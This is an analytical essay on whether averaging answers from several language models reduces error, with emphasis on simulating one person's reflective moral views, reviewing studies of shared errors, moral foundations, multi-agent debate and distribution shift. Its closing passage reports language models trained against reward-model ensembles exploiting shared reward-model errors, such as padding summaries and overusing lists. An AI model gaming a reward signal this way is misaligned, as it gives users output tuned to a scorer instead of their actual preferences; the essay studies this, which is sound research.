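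The reference labels partly depended on the vote, though. The researchers had generated each product description with an intended label, and they accepted that label without human review whenever the vote matched it, which happened for 89% of the products. In those cases the vote was always scored as correct, and a judge that disagreed with it was scored as wrong even if the judge was right. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12, so the effect is small, but it could still matter if the vote's lead over the best judge is also small.

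The nine models are worth far fewer than nine independent opinions, but these figures do not show that using all nine is no better than using one. For a numerical estimate whose errors average zero over questions, an ensemble worth 2.18 independent members would have a root-mean-square error about a third lower than a single model's.

### Questions that defeat every model

An effective number summarizes how errors overlap in pairs, but a user also needs to know how often all the models in an ensemble are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When every model is wrong, any rule that returns one model's answer must also be wrong, whether it takes a majority vote or sends each question to the most suitable model. If this happens on a share β of the questions,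 such a rule can be right on at most 1 − β of them.

All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β, the share that every model failed, was 5.2%. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, could therefore have solved only the other 94.8%, about 11 points more than the 83.6% solved by the best single model.

Pairwise correlations can't reveal this ceiling. Chen proves it with three models that are each wrong half the time, where every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, exactly as if their errors were independent. These facts are compatible with two very different situations:

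| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Case B | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

In case A, at least one model is right on every question, so the ceiling is 100%. In case B, the ceiling is 75%. But on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would be right only 25% of the time in case A and 75% in case B. A majority vote can therefore fall far below a high ceiling.

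In the real data, a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed share. Turkmen and colleagues had found that the same kind of statistical model closely reproduced the joint failures of 12 language models. The two results may be compatible, because Chen found that the underestimate grew with the number of language models. The exact size of the underestimate is uncertain because all 67 models failed together on only 17 problems.

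The ceiling does not apply to a mean, because a mean can differ from every model's answer. Suppose the true value of Joan's weight for wild animals is 30. If ten models put it at 20 and ten put it at 40, all twenty are wrong, but their mean is exactly right. If all twenty answers lie between 45 and 70, the mean must be too high as well. For numerical questions, the damaging case is when every model errs in the same direction.

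Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more diverse than they are. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. With so many models and so few options, at least one will often guess correctly. Chen then removed the options and put the questions to 18 models. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. Five language models graded these answers, and the share of questions that all 18 failed ranged from 3.8% under the most lenient grading rule to 24.1% under the strictest. A weight from 0 to 100 is more like an answer without options, so lucky guesses would hide fewer of the models' errors about Joan.

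### When nobody knows which member is best

Several researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because it is no more accurate than the best single model. The strongest example is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The table adds the results of the nine-judge panel on four tasks.

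| Task | Members | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI collection (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI collection (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Choosing the better of two replies (Kohli) | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The researchers could identify the best model only because they had the answers. For someone who can't tell the models apart, the relevant comparison is between the vote and the average model. The Colombian models were right 74.6% of the time on average, so a user who picked one at random would expect to do almost 10 points worse than the vote, which beat 11 of the 15 models. On the MNLI sentence pairs, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the vote.

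A user could instead guess which model is best from the models' records on other tests. This would have worked fairly well for Colombian law, because the models ranked in much the same order in all ten areas. It is less reliable for the sentence pairs, where Qwen3-32B was the best judge on the MNLI collection and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on the SNLI collection, although the task was the same. A model's rank on law exams or sentence pairs is even weaker evidence of how well it simulates Joan.

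A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model because weaker models can outvote it. Across every possible trio from a pool of 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of questions. But when the models were similarly accurate, three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than three samples from the best one, and they were more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the data. Their errors correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. On mathematics the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. So someone who doesn't know which model simulates Joan best has a modest reason to use several strong models, and a reason not to add weak ones just for variety.

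### Hard questions, tempting options and wrong keys

This overlap may come from a shared prior, a common lean that the models picked up from similar training. It could also come from the tests themselves. The cause doesn't matter to a user who only wants good exam answers, but it matters for Joan, because a correlation that comes from the design of an exam may not carry over to her.

The most obvious rival explanation is that some questions are hard, so even models with nothing in common could all miss them. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models missed and checking whether their wrong answers match. Goel and colleagues found that models were about equally similar on easy and hard questions, and slightly more similar on the hardest. However, they defined a hard question as one that few models got right, so their measure of difficulty depends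 on the same errors it is meant to explain.

Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Shuffling each judge's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the overlap. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

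Tempting wrong options are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the Colombian benchmark, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models may share a misconception, or the question may include an especially tempting wrong option. Data on which wrong options people choose would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a wrong option that most people choose needs no special explanation when models choose it too. The leaderboards do not include such data.

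Shared errors on Kohli's task are less likely to come from trick questions, because every sentence pair has the same three possible labels and nobody wrote a misleading answer for each pair. All nine judges got 51 pairs wrong. On 26 of these, the panel saw a contradiction where people did not, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. These errors look more like a shared bias toward that label than the result of trick questions.

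Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make correct answers look like shared mistakes, especially among the best models. Suppose, with invented figures, that two strong models are both marked wrong on 50 questions. On 30 of these, the key is mistaken and both models gave the true answer. On the other 20, both are wrong and choose the same wrong answer by chance a third of the time. They would appear to share about 73% of their errors. If two weak models were both marked wrong on 400 questions, 20 of them because of the key, the same chance rate would give an apparent agreement of only about 37%. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the increase in agreement with accuracy that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues observed, since both groups treated the benchmarks' answers as correct.

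Other researchers checked at least some of their answer keys. For a set of programming problems, Chen kept only the 63 for which a known correct solution passed the tests, and all 18 models still failed on five. The mathematics problems were not filtered this way, and a few wrong keys would matter a lot among 17 failures. Kohli reversed the 28 labels on which people had split evenly, and the results hardly changed. But on the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, about 35% of people had given the panel's answer, so some of the panel's verdicts were defensible.

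Manrique and colleagues examined the hardest Colombian questions individually and found five that no model answered correctly. Two of these had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one referred to a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. None clearly shows a false belief that all fifteen models had learned in training. Another question, which only one model answered correctly, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

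The best evidence that training contributes to shared mistakes is the difference between base and instruction-tuned models. Both answered the same questions, with the same options and answer keys, so flaws in the test can't easily explain why similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned models. Tuning may also make models more confident, which can raise the CAPA score, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

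Some of these causes don't apply to Joan's case. When models estimate the weight she would give to wild animals, there are no tempting wrong options and no answer key that could be mistaken, so an estimate of two or three votes may be too low. But the models would also all rely on the same record of her, and anything misleading or missing in it could mislead them all in the same way. The exam figures could therefore overstate or understate how often the models would make the same mistake about Joan.

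The test on twenty of Joan's hidden questionnaire answers is too small to also measure how strongly different models' errors correlate. If two models' errors correlated at 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72, a range that includes both no correlation and a strong one. Kohli's effective number stabilized only after about 200 questions. Testing ten people with twenty hidden answers each would supply that many, and would also show whether the models misjudge different people in the same way.

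## Whether moral judgments show the same shared errors

Exam questions come with an answer key, and moral dilemmas don't. Researchers who study the moral judgments of language models therefore compare them with what people think now, which is not the same as measuring their error about a reflective view:

model's answer − reflective view = (model's answer − present opinion) − (reflective view − present opinion)

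Suppose people rate an act of disloyalty at 2.4 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, and a model rates it at 1.8, a difference of 0.6. If long reflection would lower the people's rating to 1.8, the model's rating matches their reflective view. If reflection would raise it to 2.8, the model's error about that view is 1 point.

If people would change their opinions on reflection, the change would add the same amount to the gap between each model's answer and present opinion. This can make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. Subtracting one model's answer from another's removes this shared amount, so researchers can still measure how much the models disagree. That disagreement limits how much error averaging across models can remove.

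Most of these studies also test models' own judgments rather than their predictions of a described person's judgments. The findings are relevant to Joan mainly because the model's prior fills the gaps in her record.

### Care and fairness before loyalty and sanctity

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, sorts moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to build 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one per foundation. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families all chose the care and fairness actions most often and rarely chose the sanctity or loyalty ones.

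The main exceptions appeared when a model had only one action to accept or reject. GPT-4o rarely picked the sanctity action from a list but accepted it fairly often when it was the only one. Some of the pattern therefore depends on how the question is asked, and a user can average out that part by varying the format. GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas and graded their quality, and the researchers found it hard to make all six actions equally compelling. By their count, the final set represents care in 1,068 dilemmas and sanctity in only 803. Every model would choose a weak sanctity option less often, which would look like a shared bias against sanctity.

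Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged for a 2015 paper. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. Twenty-one models from six developers rated how wrong each act was. On average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, with the widest gap for loyalty.

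For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, and they had moved in the same direction. This resembles the finding that more accurate models share more of their exam errors. If the American average were the target, better models would make averaging less useful. But Americans might also care less about curfews after long reflection, in which case the larger models could be closer to the reflective view than the smaller ones. (Whether models might converge because they have found something true about morality is a further question.)

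Kirgis calls the results preliminary because they rest on few scenarios and one sample of people. The survey is also about ten years older than most of the models, so the gap includes any change in American opinion since then.

A lean like this could matter a great deal for Joan. Her wish to leave the countryside alone is closer to sanctity than to care, while the suffering of fledglings is a matter of care. If the models all give too much weight to care and too little to sanctity, they could all overestimate the weight she would give to wild animals, and pooling their answers would not correct the error.

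### The reasons behind the verdicts

Different models can also give the same reasons for their judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral cases and, for 300 of them, also chose their reasons from fixed lists. The three leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, each matched the human majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the cases. Pairs of these models agreed with each other 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for pairs of people.

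The models' reasons were more alike than people's, as the table shows. The first two rows measure overlap between the sets of principles chosen, where 1 means identical sets. The last two rows give the share of cases in which a pair chose the same reason.

| Type of reason | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
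| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a claim to fair treatment holds or fails | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two called it irrelevant to the duty to pay. Every model also rejected it, but as morally wrong. They were responding more to the theft than to the question about the toll. In general, the models also gave less weight to keeping promises than people did.

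In the table, a person and a model overlapped on principles almost as much as two people did, so the models are not especially unlike people in this respect. But they are unusually similar to one another, which is what matters for averaging, because a consideration missing from one model's answers is likely to be missing from the others' too. The human comparison is also narrow, since all five annotators had a broadly Central European background. Machidon and colleagues do not treat the annotators' majority view as moral truth.

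Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that models' free-text explanations were similarly narrow. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

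The researchers also measured the variety of values with normalized entropy, which is 0 when every explanation cites the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The researchers call the mismatch between people and models in judgments and values the pluralistic moral gap.

Some of this gap is expected, because the human explanations came from many different people, while the researchers put each dilemma to the same few models repeatedly. Fifty explanations from Joan would presumably vary less than fifty from strangers. So a narrow range of values isn't necessarily an error in a simulation of one person, but it is one if models rarely mention the consideration that would decide the matter for that person.

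### Disagreements that averaging could use

On contested questions, models differ more than these figures suggest. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum on which commenters had disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose one of five verdicts before seeing another model's answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on 66% of the dilemmas, while Gemini agreed with each of them on only 53% to 54%.

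Much of the disagreement comes from a general difference in leniency. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in about 80% of the dilemmas, whereas Gemini cleared the poster in about half and blamed them in about a third. If the two models had cleared posters at random at those rates, they would still have both cleared the same poster in more than 40% of the dilemmas, and their actual agreement is not much higher.

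The error from differences like these shrinks as a user adds models. Kirgis also found that models from the same developer tended to cluster. OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. Using models from several developers therefore makes more sense for contested moral questions than the similarity of their reasons might suggest.

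Russo and colleagues tested how much pooling helps. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The best single models missed the human share by an average of 25 percentage points, and a panel of ten models missed it by 22. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the panel reduced the gap from about 34 points to about 30. A model that always answered "acceptable" would have missed by roughly 50 points on those dilemmas.

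The ten models differed enough for pooling to help, but about seven eighths of the gap remained. Models given the ages and genders of typical commenters did no better than the best models without those descriptions. But telling models which values people tend to cite on a given topic improved the match by 64%, according to the researchers. As with the corrections fitted to survey answers, the large gain came from human data. The target was also the spread of opinion in a crowd, not one person's view.

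### Letting the models discuss the dilemma

Some ensembles have their members discuss a question before they answer. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using classic dilemmas in which harming one person, or breaking a moral rule, benefits more people. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. A model either rated the harmful act from 1 to 7 on its own or discussed it for six rounds with one or two copies of itself.

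Groups found the harmful act more acceptable. The estimated effect was 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.4 times as high in groups. The shift was concentrated in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, where the effect was 0.59 and the odds were 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch.

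All six models shifted in the same direction. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, at 1.65, followed by Qwen3 at 1.23, Llama 3.3 at 0.80, QwQ at 0.69 and Qwen2.5 at 0.68. For GPT-4.1 it was 0.57 and was statistically significant only in groups of three.

Discussion shifts a model's typical answer, which averaging separate answers does not do. Because discussion shifted all six models in the same direction, combining groups built from different models would not cancel the shift.

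It is unclear whether the shift is an error. Human groups also become more willing to accept such harms, and arguing with other people is a plausible part of reflection. But in a recent study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, human groups shifted because they paid more attention to consequences, whereas the models' patterns varied. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when that produced the best outcome, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcomes, which is hard to defend as a result of reflection. Unlike the groups, the solo models did not go through six rounds, so some of the shift may come from longer reconsideration rather than from interaction with other models.

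Discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the facts of 710 contested moral cases among copies of one model, gave each copy a starting opinion and let them talk for three rounds. They then checked how many of the important facts still appeared in any copy's reply. When every copy could read all the others' replies, 47% of these facts remained with GPT-4.1, 77% with Gemini 3 and 78% with Qwen 3.5. When GPT-4.1's copies passed messages along a chain, 36% remained. The copies' opinions also converged, and their final positions stayed anchored in the underlying model's prior.

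A fact that no model repeats may still have influenced the answer, so these figures probably overstate how much information the models lost. But suppose a user gives each of five simulated Joans a different bundle of her letters and has them confer. If the passage about the countryside drops out of the discussion after one round, the final answer will depend less on her record and more on the prior. Giving every simulation all the letters and averaging their separate answers avoids this loss.

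When different models debate, the outcome can depend on which one changes its verdict less readily, whereas in a plain average the user chooses each model's weight. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3% of the dilemmas it debated with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41%. The joint verdicts therefore mostly moved towards GPT-4.1's, although nothing suggests that its judgments were better. When the models answered in turn, with earlier answers visible to later models, GPT-4.1 became one of the models more likely to adopt the others' verdicts.

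### Coherent averages of incoherent choices

Averaging separate answers can also make a model's values look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical safety, and each set of questions covered all 21 possible pairs of principles. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave twelve sets per model, or 60 in all.

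If a model ranks the principles, it should not choose principle A over B, B over C, and C over A. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 13 sets passed a second test, which allows a model to switch between several rankings as long as each is coherent. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over its twelve sets, four of the five models passed both tests, with nearly identical rankings that put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed the second test on its averaged choices but not on any single set.

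An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that a model judges the first wrong in a pair to be worse than the second.

| Comparison | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty or desecration | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Desecration or disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cruelty or disloyalty | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In set 1, the model mostly treats cruelty as worse than desecration, desecration as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than cruelty, so its judgments form a circle. In set 2, the circle is reversed. The averages give a consistent ranking of the three that neither set contains.

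Some of this smoothing is useful. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This noise comes from the form of the question, and averaging over both orders is the right way to remove it. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to justify, because it merges different questions. Someone could sensibly think mild unkindness is worse than mild disloyalty but grave disloyalty is worse than grave unkindness.

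The agreement between the four models is also weaker evidence of shared values than it looks. At every level of severity, people had rated the examples of physical harm as worse than the examples of disloyalty, so the models may have just recognized the more serious cases. All five models also answered without reasoning, whereas a simulated reflector would reason first. Reasoning might make the choices more coherent, but Wasson and colleagues leave that open.

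Averaging a thousand simulations could mislead Joan by producing a clear ranking of her values even if most of the simulations contradict themselves. These contradictions resemble what Yudkowsky calls muddle, and a user who looks only at the average would not know about them. Checking each simulation for circular preferences before averaging would reveal them, but it would require asking about the same values several times.

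### Giving more weight to models that agree

A plain average also treats a careless model like a careful one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, tried to fix this without an answer key. Their models scored how acceptable the conduct was in 42,501 Reddit dilemmas, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral theories. The method assumes that each case is either acceptable or not and alternates between two steps:

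1. It combines all the models' scores into a probability that the case is acceptable.
2. It takes those probabilities as correct and works out each model's typical score for acceptable and for unacceptable cases, and how much its scores vary.

The results of the second step set each model's influence in the next round, and the process repeats until the numbers stabilize. A model gains influence if its scores separate the cases the group accepts from those it rejects.

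Weighting the models protects the combined opinion against a useless member. The researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain mean, the combined opinion matched the fake model more closely than it matched any real one, because the fake model's extreme scores moved the mean more than the others' moderate scores did. The weighted method gave the fake model almost no weight.

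The method can also ignore or reverse the scores of a model that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose scores vary around a model's typical score for each kind of case with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model in the majority typically gives 0.7 to cases the group accepts and 0.3 to cases it rejects, so a score of 0.7 from this model multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.4. A model whose scores are unrelated to the group's verdicts has the same typical score for both kinds of case, so its scores leave the odds unchanged. A model that regularly opposes the group typically gives 0.3 to the accepted cases and 0.7 to the rejected ones. When it gives 0.7, the method divides the odds by about 7.4, so it counts the model's approval as evidence against the act.

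A model that disagrees with the others on only a few questions keeps its influence, although they can still outvote it on those questions. The method most reduces the influence of a model whose answers differ on a whole class of questions, whether because it is confused or because its judgment is better.

The method also multiplies the models' evidence as if their errors were independent. Three majority models that each give 0.7 together raise the odds by a factor of about 400, but if they are near copies with the same prior, the factor should be little more than 7.4. Models that share an error agree with one another, so the method rates them as reliable and counts their evidence several times.

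Yuan and colleagues then retrained Llama2-13B, an outlier that agreed poorly with the group on deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and on utilitarianism. They adjusted how the model represents the names of these theories to bring its answers closer to the consensus. Its agreement score, out of 100, rose from 38 to 59 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism.

Llama2-13B is a small, old model and may well have got both theories wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that they aim for "coherence over correctness" and that what makes one moral consensus better than another is still an open question. But if four models put Joan at 60 and a fifth puts her at 30 because it gave weight to her remarks about the countryside, retraining the fifth towards the others would remove the only accurate estimate in the ensemble.

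## Whether the gains survive on unfamiliar questions

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions people ask a model and those its training data covered. Simulated reflection involves it almost by definition. Training data includes what people believe and many accounts of people changing their minds, but not the conclusions anyone reached through idealized reflection, because nobody has completed any. An ensemble that helps on exam questions or Reddit dilemmas might therefore help much less with simulated reflection.

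Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the link between input and answer the same, while concept drift is a change in the link itself. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the subject, illustrates concept drift with a word that once signalled a negative opinion and then became slang for something good. The survey reports that language models cope fairly well with mild covariate shifts because their training data are so broad, but can fail abruptly under severe ones, such as a switch to highly specialized jargon.

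Joan's case involves both. A user might ask about the suffering of simulated animals inside a computer, which she has never considered and few people have written about. Reflection could also change what her record implies. Her love of unspoilt countryside is a fairly good sign that she would oppose intervening in nature today, but after years of study it might go with support for intervening. Such a change can't be detected from the wording of a question, since a question about Joan's view after a thousand years of thought is still in ordinary English.

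### What thirty draws can do

The weighted average that described the effect of Joan's letters also gives a rough prediction for unfamiliar questions. A model gives weight w to evidence about the person and 1 − w to the model prior.

Suppose a user asks how much weight Joan would give, after long reflection, to the suffering of pigs on factory farms and to the suffering of simulated animals. For simplicity, assume that her reflective view is 70 and the model prior is 40 on both questions, and that single draws scatter around the weighted average with a standard deviation of 10. Joan has written a lot about pigs, so w is 0.9 and the draws centre on 67. She has written nothing about simulated animals, so w is 0.2 and the draws centre on 46.

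For the mean of K draws with standard deviation s,

expected squared error = (1 − w)² × (prior − true view)² + s²/K

| | Pigs (w = 0.9) | Simulated animals (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of one draw | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| Root-mean-square error of thirty draws | 3.5 | 24.1 |
| Error correlation between two draws | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Effective number of thirty draws | 8.8 | 1.2 |

The last two rows assume a large set of such questions on which the prior is too low as often as it is too high. Averaging thirty draws cuts the error by two thirds for pigs but by only 7% for simulated animals. It reduces the noise equally in both cases, removing 96.7 of squared error, but noise is only a small part of the error on the unfamiliar question.

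The example assumes that Joan's record points to exactly the right answer, that every draw gives it the same weight, and that draws scatter equally on both questions. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If draws about simulated animals had a standard deviation of 20, a single draw would be off by 31.2 points and the average of thirty by 24.3. Averaging would then cut the error by 22% instead of 7%, but the remaining error would be almost the same as in the example.

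Using several models complicates the prediction further. If five models have priors of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, their estimates for pigs range only from 65 to 69, because they all rely on the same letters. Their estimates for simulated animals range from 30 to 62. Models can therefore disagree more when there is less evidence, but their mean for simulated animals is still 46, which is 24 points too low.

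Small losses add up over many rounds of reflection, even if each step is small and familiar enough for a model to predict. If each round of simulated reflection kept 90% of the weight on Joan's own record, w would be 0.9 after one round and about 0.2 after fifteen.

In the table, ensembles still beat their members on unfamiliar questions, but their advantage shrinks and the members' errors become more correlated. These three claims are easy to confuse, but real data could support any one without the others. The ambiguity decomposition partly guarantees the first.

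### Distorted images and polar weather

The most hopeful evidence is old for machine learning and mostly concerns image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a network on the same data from different random starting points and pooled their predictions as an ensemble. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. Every method lost accuracy as the distortion grew, but ensembles were the most accurate on the distorted images. At high distortion, their confidence also matched their accuracy better than other methods' did. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

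In a test on online advertisements, the researchers replaced more and more of the category labels with random ones. As the share of random labels rose, the ensembles' lead over other methods generally widened, although one of these methods overtook them on one measure once that share passed 60%.

The same experiments are discouraging for anyone hoping to correct simulations with Joan's hidden questionnaire answers. A standard correction, which adjusts a network's confidence to fit held-out familiar data, worked well on familiar images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. On the shifted advertising data, it made predictions worse.

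*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) argues that an ensemble might be more robust than one network because each member picks up different accidental patterns from the training data, so the effects of these patterns partly cancel. For example, one network might recognize cows partly by the grass and another partly by a fence. A photograph of a cow on a grassy hill without a fence would mislead only the second.

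Malinin and colleagues' weather data fit this argument. Ten models, each a collection of decision trees grown from a different random seed, learned to predict air temperature in tropical, dry and mild climates. The researchers then tested the models in those climates and in snowy and polar ones at a different time of year.

| Test data | Error of a single model (°C) | Error of the ensemble (°C) | Reduction |
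|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar climates | 1.60 | 1.52 | 5% |
| Snowy and polar climates | 2.60 | 2.37 | 9% |

On this task, averaging helped more in unfamiliar climates than in familiar ones. A rough calculation from the figures, assuming all ten members were equally accurate, suggests that the correlation between their errors fell from about 0.89 in familiar climates to 0.81 in unfamiliar ones. But the ensemble in polar climates was still far less accurate than a single model in familiar ones. The shift added a full degree to a single model's error, and averaging removed less than a quarter of that increase.

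In these tests, a blurred photograph of a cow still contains evidence of a cow, and a polar weather station still reports measurements. Joan's record, however, may contain nothing about simulated animals, so the members may have much less to interpret in different ways.

### One better network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, agreed that ensembles beat their members on unfamiliar images but doubted that they offer any special protection. They plotted networks' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Single networks fell close to a straight line, and ensembles of four fell on the same line. So if averaging raises accuracy on familiar images from 90% to 92%, the ensemble does about as well on unfamiliar images as a single network that scores 92% on familiar ones. Ensembles of different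 architectures also fell on the line.

Disagreement among the members didn't explain the gain either. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but hardly more than on familiar images about which the individual networks were equally unsure. In one comparison, an ensemble and a larger single network helped on largely the same images. Their improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones.

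Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to rule this out. They enlarged a single network by doubling its number of filters and found no improvement at medium and high distortion. The two results may be compatible, because a larger network isn't always more accurate. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that had reached the same accuracy on familiar images, and admit that training such a network can be difficult.

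Making an ensemble's members more diverse does not always help. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a 2023 follow-up by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, studied nearly 600 ensembles, using training methods that pushed the members' predictions apart or together. Pushing them apart helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, whose members lost more accuracy than the ensemble gained from their disagreement. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using stronger members helped much more, even though they disagreed less. The mixed teams that answered Fermi questions showed much the same pattern.

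Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If each member of an ensemble has more random features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals one infinitely wide network. A finite ensemble is close to a single network with the same total number of parameters. The members all learn from the same data, so averaging them has much the same effect as training one larger network on that data.

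The theorem doesn't cover language models. If something similar holds for them, averaging several versions of one model would approximate a larger model trained on the same text, including any lean the text produces. That would be good for weather forecasts but is less reassuring for Joan, because larger models leaned further from American moral opinion in Kirgis's study, whether or not that is an improvement.

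So the claim that ensembles still beat their members under shift has solid support. The claim that their advantage shrinks has much less support in these experiments, where the advantage sometimes grew. The best argument that it shrinks is still the arithmetic of the two questions about Joan, which applies when there is little evidence and the members share a prior.

### Reward models that approve the same mistakes

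Reward models are closer to simulated reflection because they estimate what people would prefer. A developer trains a reward model on human choices between pairs of replies, and it learns to score new replies. The developer then trains a language model to produce replies that score highly. This causes a distribution shift, because the language model's replies become less like the ones people compared.

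Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much an ensemble helps in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model read. They fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar pairs of summaries, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8.

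The reward models diverged on new material. When two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Further training of the language model lowered agreement between the reward models' rankings, especially for those from different pretraining runs. The five models with different priors about Joan similarly agree where evidence is plentiful and diverge where it is scarce.

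An ensemble can use this disagreement. In one test, reward models chose among several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the chosen one beat a summary from the original language model. A single reward model's choice won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately won 90%. Compared with a single model, the separately pretrained ensemble lost about a third less often, and the ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning lost about a seventh less often. The larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it judged, so it could share some of their errors. A second judge that had not seen those comparisons also favoured the ensembles.

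However, some errors were common to every member. Language models trained to satisfy the ensemble:

- wrote about half of their helpful replies as lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the human data;
- doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the source, when the goal was a good summary;
- wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, when the goal was factual accuracy.

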